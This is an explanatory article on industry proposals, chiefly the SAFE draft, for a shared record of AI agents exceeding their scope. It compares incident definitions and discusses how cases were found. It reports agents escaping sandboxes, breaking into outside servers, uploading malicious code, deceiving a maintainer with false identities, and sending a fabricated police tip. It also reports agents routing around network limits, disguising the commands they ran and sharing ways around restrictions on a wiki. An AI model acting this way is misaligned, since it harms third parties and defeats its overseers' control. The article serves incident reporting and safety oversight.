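# Industry proposals for a shared record of AI agent misbehaviour

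## Agents that exceed their instructions and the proposals to record them

A shared record of AI agent misbehaviour collects reports from many companies of AI agents doing things that the organisations running them had not authorised. An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and takes actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had broken into the computers of outside organisations. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published the most detailed plan for such a record so far, a draft scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Under SAFE, companies would report these events in confidence so that others can learn from them.

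When a company's agent misbehaves, the company usually investigates by itself, and most of what it learns stays inside the company. *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the Linux Foundation announcement that accompanied the draft, gives this as the main reason for the scheme.

### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. To take actions, it needs a program around it, called a harness, that carries out its requests. The harness sends the model a task and a list of available tools, such as a command line, a web browser and a code repository. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The harness runs the tool and returns the result as text, which the model uses to make its next request. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops the loop.

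How far these actions reach depends largely on the agent's credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that other computers accept as proof that a request is allowed. An agent that can read public web pages without credentials can also change a company's database if it has an administrator's key. For this reason, GitLab, which sells software for writing and storing code, treats its own agents as privileged users. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) describes giving each agent an explicit identity and a restricted set of tools and permissions, and keeping its actions open to audit.

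*AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, a post by NVIDIA, the chipmaker that founded the Open Secure AI Alliance, likens the model to a brain and the harness to a body. The comparison is only partly helpful, because operators can and do build harnesses that refuse some of the model's requests. Operators can also place the refusal outside the harness. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* separates the harness, which requests an action, from an enforcement layer at the affected system, which allows, narrows or blocks it. This separation is presumably attractive because an agent has a harder time tampering with a control outside its own software.

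Every instruction and tool call passes through the harness, so it can also keep a trace, a time-ordered log of the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and results. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, called the harness the agent's flight recorder.

The company that trained the model (the developer) and the company that runs the agent (the operator) are often different, and each has only part of the information about what went wrong. A bank may run an agent on a model it rents from OpenAI and a harness it bought from another company. If that agent gets into a third party's server, the fault could lie with the model, a permission the bank set too broadly, a tool, or the person responsible for supervising the agent. The SAFE proposal therefore calls for reviews of the whole system, including human operations and the supply chain.

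### What "rogue" means

The press has mostly settled on "rogue" as the word for agents that do things nobody asked them to do. Axios used it in the title *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, and Cybersecurity Dive wrote of OpenAI models that "went rogue". NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation avoided the word when they announced SAFE.

In terms an investigator can check, a "rogue" agent is one that acted outside its scope, meaning the actions, systems and data that the operator authorised it to use for a task. An agent can exceed its scope by acting on an unauthorised target, even if the type of action was authorised. In the tests behind the July disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic were measuring how well their models could hack, so the models were supposed to break into computers, but nobody had authorised them to break into those particular ones.

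In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody objects that "rogue" is an anthropomorphism that is useful for headlines but obscures many important issues. The July cases support him on at least one of them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Anthropic's models attacked real targets in evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. A story about a rogue agent tends to leave out whoever made that error. Yet Moody admits that it is hard to see what other words would describe agents pressing one another to sacrifice their own tasks for the sake of the group.

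Even if the objection is right, the events may still need a name, whatever caused them. Security teams already have a procedure for software flaws in which someone finds the flaw, a public catalogue gives it a number, and the vendor issues a patch. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that this procedure does not fit an agent that finds and uses access it should never have reached, because there is no patch to issue and no vulnerability to number. This slightly overstates the case, since OpenAI's models used previously unknown software flaws on their way to the outside world, and each of those flaws can be numbered and patched. But fixing them does not stop the next agent from looking for a way out, and the catalogue has no entry for that behaviour.

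Leaving motive out of the definition also avoids a question that even the developer may be unable to settle. In one of the July incidents, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly stated that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic judged that there was clear evidence that the internet access was real, and that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When its researchers altered the transcript to make this clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. People could argue for a long time about whether the model believed it was in a simulation, but it uploaded the package to a public server either way.

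The SAFE draft likewise states, in a passage quoted by Axios, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." Under the draft, a mistaken belief that the environment was simulated may explain an incident but does not remove the duty to report it.

### Attacks, excesses and wrong answers

An agent that exceeds its task is easily confused with one that an attacker has taken over or one that makes a mistake. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a broken program and lets it read the program's files, one of which contains a password for a supplier's server. If, without being told to, the agent logs in with that password and copies a working version of the code, it has exceeded its task.

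Now suppose an outsider hides a line of text in one of the files telling any agent that reads it to post the password on a website, and the agent does so. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. Because an attacker is directing the agent, investigators can look for a culprit in the usual way.

An agent may also use only what it is allowed to use, but report that a program works when it does not. This is a wrong answer, which can be expensive but does harm only if someone relies on it. The remedy is better testing of the agent's work.

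These categories are harder to separate than the example suggests. An agent with permission to tidy a folder may delete the wrong file in it, which is a mistake within its scope. A criminal who uses an agent to attack a hospital is that agent's operator, so the agent is following its instructions. The supplier in the example may see the same unfamiliar login whether the agent used the password or the outsider got it from the website. Someone has to examine the trace to tell which happened, which is a reason to preserve evidence before classifying the event.

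It is also harder to judge whether an agent exceeded its scope when the operator didn't define that scope clearly. If the company never said whether the agent could use passwords it came across, its engineers may disagree afterwards about whether the login was allowed. The question would be much easier to answer if they had written the limits down beforehand.

The login in the example is an incident because the agent acted outside its scope and affected someone else. If the supplier's server had rejected the password, it would have been a near miss. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable part of a shared record because, unlike break-ins, they never get published. He may well be right, but near misses are also the easiest events for a company to overlook.

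### From the July disclosures to a draft

The proposals followed the disclosures closely. On 21 July OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. NVIDIA and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed three incidents and said that the two affected organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the activity. In the first week of August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had engaged in sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. By the time the SAFE draft came out, the problem extended beyond one laboratory, and nobody could count on affected organisations to detect such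 incidents themselves.

The alliance's first concern was open models, which anyone may download, inspect and run, rather than reporting. NVIDIA's launch post, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, mostly argues for such models. Its main example is the Hugging Face intrusion. Closed AI tools blocked the forensic work because they could not tell defender from attacker, so Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with an open model on its own machines. The post also asks regulators to treat open models as defensive assets. SAFE came a week later and does not depend on these arguments, but it was developed within a coalition that already favoured open models.

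The draft appeared on 4 August, as the Black Hat security conference began in Las Vegas. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members of the alliance wrote it. The agents had broken into one of the organisations that took part in the drafting. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many large open-source software projects, helped draft the text and published it as a request for comments. Anyone can read it on the code-sharing site GitHub, raise an issue or propose changes to the wording.

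Under the proposal, members would report incidents and near misses confidentially, and the exchange would ensure that affected organisations were told. Analysts would search the reports for recurring control failures, where safeguards that should have stopped an agent repeatedly did not. They would use these findings to make evidence-based recommendations that organisations can check for themselves. The Linux Foundation mentions reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations as possible products. It describes the purpose as learning rather than blame or enforcement, and cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a precedent. Government agencies could take part as observers, without control over the exchange.

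The announcements leave some doubt about whether SAFE would cover only incidents involving agents. NVIDIA presents it as a way to learn from such incidents, while the Linux Foundation refers to AI security incidents in general and, as Infosecurity Magazine noted, does not mention agents specifically. It is also unclear whether disclosure would be mandatory. NVIDIA describes the text as guidelines, whereas Axios reports that it would require participating companies to disclose certain events. Most likely, joining would be voluntary but would bring obligations.

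### Who has joined, and where the draft stands

By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 member organisations. Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them, and described uptake of the guidelines as uncertain. SiliconANGLE listed Google as absent too. These absences are awkward because events at OpenAI and Anthropic led to the scheme. Microsoft, Mistral and SpaceXAI, which also train large models, are members. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic develop several of the most capable closed models, and they are planning a standards body of their own.

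NVIDIA transferred the alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, according to The Stack, which still counted OpenAI and Anthropic as non-members. The Linux Foundation (2026) followed with a press release on 14 September. The foundation had been a partner since the launch, with the declared role of providing neutral ground on which competitors can work together (Virtualization Review, 2026). The transfer should make it harder to dismiss SAFE as an NVIDIA project. However, a developer of closed models may think the foundation favours open ones, given the title of the statement it published on launch day, *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (Linux Foundation, 2026). The proposal itself is meant to apply equally to open and closed systems.

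The alliance was still gaining members in the autumn, with GitLab joining on 19 October, but the draft seems to have made less progress. In early September the alliance's website listed SAFE as its current request for comments, and there has been no word since of an adopted text or a first report filed. The alliance was next in the news on 1 December, with the launch of tools that NVIDIA had developed with Microsoft and other members to assess the risks of AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* covered the launch without mentioning SAFE. It also reported that NVIDIA expects to acquire Hugging Face, which would make two of the five named drafters one company. As of December 2026, SAFE is best treated as a proposal that no one is known to have put into practice.

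### The path of a report

If the operator of the invented agent that logged in to the supplier's server belonged to SAFE, the rules would cover the event because it involved unauthorised access to a third party's system. The operator, the supplier or the model's developer would first have to notice it. The operator would then have to preserve the prompts, the trace, and the identities, permissions and credentials that the agent was using at the time. Analysts could then ask why the agent used the password, which safeguard should have stopped it, and whether another company's report concerns the same agent. The supplier would have to learn what happened on its server. Finally, the public would receive an account of the event, with any advice the analysts could support.

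These steps would overlap, and the draft calls for notification well before any analysis is finished. Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send the exchange a first confidential report within four business days, when they may know little more than that the login took place. A preliminary public account would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90.

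## Which events would have to be reported

Those deadlines start only when somebody decides that an event belongs in the record. SAFE members would decide from a short list. According to Axios, they would have to report an AI system that accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a production target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses.

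A company could apply this list quickly, which matters because the first report is due within four business days. But several of the words are open to interpretation, and a company with an embarrassing incident will be tempted to read them in a way that avoids reporting it.

### The four triggers

Unauthorised access is the simplest of the four and covers the July break-ins. An operator has to report it even if the agent only logs in to a stranger's server, looks around and leaves without changing anything.

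The word "authorisation" is ambiguous because two parties can give it. The operator authorises an agent to carry out a task, and the owner of a computer system authorises people to use it. Usually both have agreed or neither has, as in the invented case of the supplier's server, where neither company had agreed to the login. But an operator could order its agent to copy prices from a competitor's website against the site's terms, and then the agent would be within its scope and only the owner would object. Or an agent could fill in a form on a public website that anyone may use, although its operator wanted it to stay in a test environment. For a record of agents exceeding their instructions, the operator's authorisation is probably the more useful test. The advantage of using the owner's permission is that the affected organisation can check it without asking the operator.

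An agent can breach confidentiality without breaking into a system. Suppose its job is to retouch customers' photographs, and its editing tool only accepts images that are already online. The agent uploads the photographs to a public image site. The site allows uploads, so the agent has not entered any system without permission, but anyone can now see the photographs. The wording Axios gives for this trigger does not mention a third party, so it could also cover the operator's own secrets. It is less clear whether an agent breaches confidentiality by reading something or only by passing it on. Agents with broad permissions read a great deal, so if reading counts, every carelessly shared folder could lead to a report.

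The trigger for continued probing concerns the operator's response as much as the agent's behaviour. A production target is a live system that people depend on, rather than a test copy, and probing it means looking for a way in, for instance by trying passwords. Even a failed attempt becomes reportable if the probing continues after the operator has become suspicious. This puts careful operators at a disadvantage, because an operator that watches its agents closely will become suspicious early and often, while one that never opens the logs will have nothing to report under this heading. Wording such as "suspects or should have suspected" would reduce the advantage of not looking, although people would then argue about what a careful operator would have noticed.

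Which near misses would have to be reported depends mostly on how the word "certain" is interpreted. Near misses range from an agent that tries one wrong password to an agent that almost gets malicious code into a widely used program, and nobody wants a full report on every wrong password. Guidance that three US agencies issued in October 2026 offers one way to choose among them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the guidance as defining a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. That definition would exclude a single wrong password on a well-protected server, but it could still be read broadly, because people who work with capable agents can foresee many risks.

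### Why intent does not count

Under the draft, a member could not avoid reporting by showing that nobody meant harm or that the target looked like a simulation. The draft doesn't specify who must have believed the environment was simulated, so the rule presumably covers both the model and the people running it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga traces the configuration error behind Anthropic's July incidents to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, and adds that the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Without the rule, a company would have its strongest excuse for not reporting when its own mistake had let the agent out.

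The main benefit of the rule is consistency. Two companies whose agents do the same thing would file the same kind of report, whatever each concludes about the model's reasoning. They could also meet the deadline of four business days, which may be long enough to establish that an agent logged in to a server but probably not what it believed about the server.

The rule has precedents in ordinary computer security. Control Global's *Issues with Identifying Control System Cyber Incidents* (2024) quotes a definition from the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The definition counts an event that endangers a system or violates security policies as a cyber incident "whether resulting from malicious activity or not". According to the same article, government and industry still under-report incidents in industrial control systems, so a broad definition is not enough to get incidents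 reported.

Without motive as a convenient filter, the rule would produce many reports, and which events counted would depend on how people read words like "access". An agent that follows a link into a database somebody left open has arguably accessed a system without authorisation. So has an agent that logs in to the wrong customer's account because two customers use the same password. Most of these events would be harmless, and people would learn much from only a few.

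The number of reports from the large laboratories looks manageable. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates that the total is probably over 80. Even that would be about 20 a month, which a small team of analysts could read carefully.

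Ordinary businesses run agents on a much larger scale. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust. In BeyondTrust's research, coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands over four weeks, in response to about 132,000 user requests. If one command in 10,000 strayed into someone else's system, that sample alone would produce 128 reports. That rate is only an illustration, and the true one could be far lower. But a scheme with more than 120 potential members would not need a high rate to receive more reports than its operators could read.

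The rule still seems right. A company can explain in its report what the agent and its staff believed, and analysts will want to know. If the exchange needs fewer reports, it would do better to set a minimum level of seriousness than to let companies argue about motive.

### What the US guidance and the OECD count

On 16 October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, together with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten voluntary practices that cover the same events from the operator's side. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, their title uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order tells federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence". The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with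 little supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the task or maintain human oversight of it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it.

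Under this definition, an incident need not harm anyone outside the operator's organisation. An agent that switches off the software monitoring it has caused a control incident even if everything happens on the operator's own machines. SAFE's triggers don't clearly cover that case, or that of an agent that wipes its operator's customer database without permission, unless such events count among the "certain" near misses. However, the Linux Foundation speaks of sharing "operational failures", which is broader than the triggers, so a final text might still include them.

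A control incident does not have to involve computer security either. National Law Review's examples from the guidance include moving physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outside parties and making payments. According to TechRadar, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. This was deception without intrusion, since anyone can send the police a tip. If nobody had asked the model to send it, the tip was an unauthorised communication with an outside party and looks like a control incident, but it is hard to fit under SAFE's triggers.

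The word "implicit" addresses a problem with any definition based on scope, which is that operators rarely write down everything they don't want. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not place an order. Its account may well be able to place one. Under the US definition, the operator can treat the order as a breach even if nobody spelled out the limit. People will still disagree about what the task implied and which actions are "significant". The agencies' recommendation that organisations score the severity of incidents should help a little with the second question.

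The most contested part of the definition is "uninstructed". The guidance treats actions that result from prompt injection, or from a hidden backdoor deliberately built into a model, as instructed, so they are not control incidents. The Mitiga co-founder calls this exclusion a blind spot. According to Lebanon24, BeyondTrust's article objects that the distinction is hard to apply in practice, because during an incident investigators have an identity, its permissions and a record of actions, but usually don't know the agent's intention.

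The agencies' choice is defensible, because a hijacked agent and one that strays by itself need different repairs, and security teams already have procedures for hijackings. NIST also seems to know that its definition leaves gaps. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans to update its main incident-response guide and may add a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that could cause harm. For a shared record, though, the objection carries more weight, because a company that had to rule out prompt injection before filing might not file for weeks. SAFE's triggers avoid this delay because they depend on what the agent did and to whom, and the analysts can add the cause later.

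The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, calls an event an AI incident if it involves actual harm and an AI hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. Both terms apply to every kind of AI system, and the harms range from injuries involving robots to violations of fundamental rights. The OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents* includes a case in which a traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and British officials then fined an unrelated person. Neither SAFE nor the US agencies would count this case, because no agent exceeded its scope.

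The OECD post, which gives its authors' views rather than the organisation's, argues that this breadth has a drawback for security teams. The OECD's reporting framework has no fields for classifying a vulnerability or recording how widely attackers know about it, and the authors propose an extension that would add them. They also divide incidents into accidents and deliberate attacks. An agent that breaks into a server by itself doesn't fit either category well, because there is no attacker but the server's owner needs all the same information as after an attack.

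The table below gives one reading of how the three definitions apply to some of these events.

| Event | SAFE's triggers | US control incident | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent logs in to a supplier's server with a password it found | Yes | Yes | Incident if the supplier suffers harm, otherwise hazard |
| Hidden text makes an agent post that password online | Yes, as a breach of confidential information | No, because an adversary directed it | Incident if someone misuses the password, otherwise hazard |
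| An agent switches off its operator's monitoring | Not clearly | Yes | Hazard |
| A model sends the police a false tip | Not clearly | Yes, if significant | Incident if someone suffers from it, otherwise hazard |
| A camera misreads a shirt and the wrong person gets a fine | No | No | Incident |

### The UK institute's 122 test runs

A case from the UK's AI Security Institute shows why the differences matter. In July 2026 the institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge. Eurasia Review reports that the institute found 19 unauthorised real-world actions across 10 of the 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source repository (a public store of a program's code) and used false identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm from any of the actions.

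Under SAFE, the attempt on the repository is probably a near miss. Open-source projects generally let strangers propose changes, so the agent may not have accessed anything without authorisation. If the maintainer had accepted the change, people who installed the program could have run the malicious code on their own machines, so the attempt is a strong candidate for the "certain" near misses that members would report. But it isn't clear that anyone would have had to report it. The institute that ran the agents is a government agency, and government agencies would take part in SAFE only as observers. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not members of the alliance.

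Under the US definition, the same event is a full control incident if the agent counts as highly capable. Nobody had told it to deceive a maintainer. The limit it broke was at least partly implicit, since the task's design left room for behaviour the institute had not intended. The maintainer's refusal doesn't change the classification, because the agent had already exceeded the limits of its task.

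Under the OECD's definitions, the event is most likely a hazard, as no harm followed. However, the maintainer had to deal with a campaign of false identities, which could itself count as a small harm. The event would then be an incident.

So a single event could be a near miss in one record, an incident in another and a hazard in a third, and their incident counts would not be comparable. The tests could also produce one report, ten or nineteen, depending on whether the person filing counts evaluations, runs or actions. The US definition allows one occurrence to include several agents and actions, which suggests grouping them. A shared record would need a rule for what counts as one event before its totals could be meaningful.

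Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but the agents were not set up like ordinary deployed products, so this is not the rate at which AI agents misbehave in general. The institute wanted to find the limits of what the models could do, so it gave them open internet access and turned off some of the safeguards that their providers normally apply. It also set them a hacking task, which few customers do.

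Such rates depend heavily on the test. Lebanon24 mentions a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. The institute's rate of one run in twelve is nearly two thousand times as high. The two counts come from different tests and may not cover the same kind of event, so the comparison is little evidence of which models are safer. Neither figure measures how often a company's agent exceeds its scope while processing invoices. The institute's tests do establish that current agents can take such actions without an attacker directing them, though a single run would have been enough to show this.

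### Twenty visa applications

A case that Anthropic disclosed in October is harder to classify. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a model under test was asked to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When that copy would not load, the model went to the State Department's public website and sent in the real form instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

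Whether SAFE's access trigger applies depends on whose authorisation counts. The model lacked Anthropic's, since its task was to use the practice copy. But the State Department puts the form online for people to submit, and the model used it in the ordinary way. If the department's permission is the test, a company could argue that there was no unauthorised access to report. The other triggers don't clearly cover the incident either, because the applications revealed no secrets as far as is known, and submitting a form is not probing for a way in.

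The episode fits the US definition better because it was an unauthorised communication with an outside party, but a company could still argue that 20 incomplete forms that nobody processed were not "significant". Under the OECD's definitions, it is at most a hazard.

This episode would be worth including in a shared record. When the imitation website stopped working, the model found the real one. Many companies test agents on imitation websites, which often fail to load. An engineer who read about the visa forms would know to block the real site before the next test, whether or not anyone at the State Department was harmed.

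### Where to set the bar

If only events that caused actual harm had to be reported, the visa forms and the UK institute's tests would probably have gone unreported. Some laws already set a similarly high bar. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to California officials, even the breach of Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A shared record with the same threshold would omit that breach, the best-known event of its kind.

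Whether an event caused harm may also be a poor guide to its importance. Krell, the security specialist who expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, told Infosecurity Magazine that agent failures are often non-deterministic, meaning that the same agent may behave differently each time it does the same task. If so, whether an event ends as a near miss or an incident depends partly on luck. For example, a tired maintainer might have accepted the malicious code that a careful one refused.

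A low bar for reporting also has problems. Analysts who receive thousands of reports about wrong passwords will start to skim, and may then skim the report of something new. Reports also take work to file. Eurasia Review concedes that careful reporting takes expertise and infrastructure, and that a standard only the largest laboratories can meet would leave smaller teams less able to share what they find. A small company that had to preserve and write up every refused tool call would probably not join a voluntary scheme.

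Older reporting systems offer some ways around this. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and considered how mandatory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels. Hospitals in the US state of Maryland have had stricter duties for more serious errors. Under an archived version of the Maryland Department of Health's *Adverse Event Decision Tree*, if an error leads to death or serious disability, the hospital must carry out a root cause analysis (a structured search for what went wrong) and submit it. If staff had to intervene to prevent such an outcome, the hospital must still do the analysis but need not submit it. For a near miss that never reached the patient, it need only consider doing one.

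The ladder prevents the state's reviewers from getting too many reports, but it also keeps most near misses inside the hospital. SAFE could hardly let near misses stay internal, because its purpose is to share such lessons beyond the companies where they happen. It could instead require longer reports for some events than for others. Members would file a full report, with the evidence, on unauthorised access, confidentiality breaches and continued probing. Near misses would need only a short form on a common template, like the brief structured record that Eurasia Review proposes, and analysts could ask for more when one looked interesting.

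Somebody would still have to decide which near misses deserve even a short form. Some definitions of a reportable event in hospitals take account of how much others could learn from it and how likely it is to happen again, as well as how much harm it caused. Those criteria are sensible, but a company can't easily judge on its own how likely an event is to happen again. The company whose test site failed to load may regard the agent's detour as a freak event. Only the exchange would see that it was the tenth such report that month, and only if the other nine companies had chosen to report theirs.

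## How incidents are discovered and how many go unrecorded

A company can decide whether to report an incident only after somebody notices it. In the known cases of 2026, sometimes the developer noticed, either from an alarm during the run or by searching old logs months later, and sometimes a stranger came across traces online. The method of discovery affects how soon anyone can act and, because every method misses some incidents, which ones a record contains.

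### An alarm during training

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training an internal research model to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, without access to the live internet. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions through it to a public chatbot. It first tested the connection by asking for the capital of France. After it got the answer, it sent 18 more questions, most of which included clues from the task.

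OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. This caused some confusion about whether it was meant to stop, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. A record with only a "time of discovery" field would leave out this delay in stopping the run, which is probably more useful to know than the delay in noticing the problem.

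Even so, OpenAI disclosed this event unusually fast. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported the disclosure on 26 September, six days after the run. Moody recounts that an alarm also alerted the UK's AI Security Institute to its agent's attempt on an open-source project in July.

Live monitoring catches only what people set it up to flag. OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training was safe to run, assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring caught it on this occasion. That one detection is weak evidence about earlier runs, in which other agents may have used the same gap without triggering an alert.

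### Searching old logs

No such alarm revealed Anthropic's three break-ins. The earliest dates to April, but the company started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reading transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. They had identified all three incidents by the next day. They notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July.

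The search found all the incidents in two days, and it could have found the April break-in in May if anyone had thought to run it then. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped, and that it and Irregular, the partner that provided the test environment, could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

The review covered 141,006 runs in which the model could have obtained internet access. Six runs led to break-ins, but four of those reached the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents. Lebanon24's figure of six incidents is therefore a count of runs. The incident rate is about one per 47,000 runs, rather than one per 23,500.

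In one of these events, PyPI's own security systems had already removed the malicious package, roughly an hour after Claude Mythos 5 uploaded it. PyPI presumably had no reason to think it was anything but ordinary malware, and its team learned from Anthropic that an AI model was involved. A list of incidents drawn from PyPI's logs would have included the package without recording that an AI agent uploaded it.

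Log searches can miss incidents too. Anthropic was looking for models that had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed, so it would probably have missed an agent that misused access it was supposed to have. The logs may also be misleading. Moody quotes Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion for the evaluation organisation METR, as saying that in about 7% of the transcripts an agent pretended to run one command while running another. The disguises she saw were fairly obvious, but she noted that more extensive ones might have been harder to detect.

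### Google's break-ins and the German wiki

Google's case became public through the press. Tom's Hardware reports that the company confirmed a story that its Gemini models had hacked three companies earlier in the year, but does not give the date when Google found out. A duty to report would have shortened the delay if Google had known for months. If Google learned of the break-ins from a journalist, it needed better monitoring first, because operators can't report incidents they haven't detected.

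The best-documented discovery by outsiders was on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that it had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A timeline by the programmer Simon Willison begins on 24 May 2026, when AI agents started posting lists of links there. On 2 June a human moderator noticed the posts and deleted them as spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, including backup copies of pages that they expected the moderator to delete. The activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, but resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents were sharing test answers and ways around their restrictions.

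The moderator was thus the first person known to have noticed, but had little reason to suspect an AI laboratory and no obvious place to send a report. OpenAI had also known about the activity for weeks without making it public, according to Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board*, which cites Reuters's sources. Outside researchers told Reuters that they found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour. They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

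OpenAI explained, in part, that it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because it affected the security of OpenAI and others, whereas it regarded the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* also reports the company as saying that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. That is a fair point, and OpenAI promised to publish its own framework. But the episode shows that an event can go unrecorded even when the company knows about it, because staff have classified it as something they have no duty to disclose.

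Once the wiki was public, other people knew what to look for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to a volunteer group that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds are a handful of posts. Much of the activity is unconfirmed, and the volunteers usually can't tell which company was running the agents. Their method is also more likely to find agents that resemble the ones already caught and that write on public pages.

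| Case | When it happened (2026) | Who noticed, and when | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring, within 15 minutes | By 26 September |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April | Anthropic, in old logs, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Google's three break-ins | Earlier in the year | Not stated by Tom's Hardware | By late September, through the press |
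| The wiki message board | 24 May to 2 July | A moderator, on 2 June, as spam; OpenAI, weeks before the disclosure; outside researchers, in late August | 4 September |

The wiki took 103 days to go from first post to publication, which is long but not extraordinary. Manifold Security, which keeps a ledger of publicly reported agent incidents, found a median of 70 days between an agent's first action and the disclosure, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* The ledger held 59 incidents at the end of October. The true median is probably longer, because the ledger omits incidents that companies haven't yet disclosed.

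### Agents that report other agents

The agents on the wiki could read one another's messages three months before the researchers read them, so agents are an attractive source of warnings. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported on 16 September that two new hotlines let agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents.

A little evidence suggests that agents will report their own misbehaviour. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says that its model Claude Opus 5.5 made only minor attempts to get around its boundaries and reported each one. However, that claim can only cover attempts that Anthropic knows about, so it would miss any that the model successfully hid.

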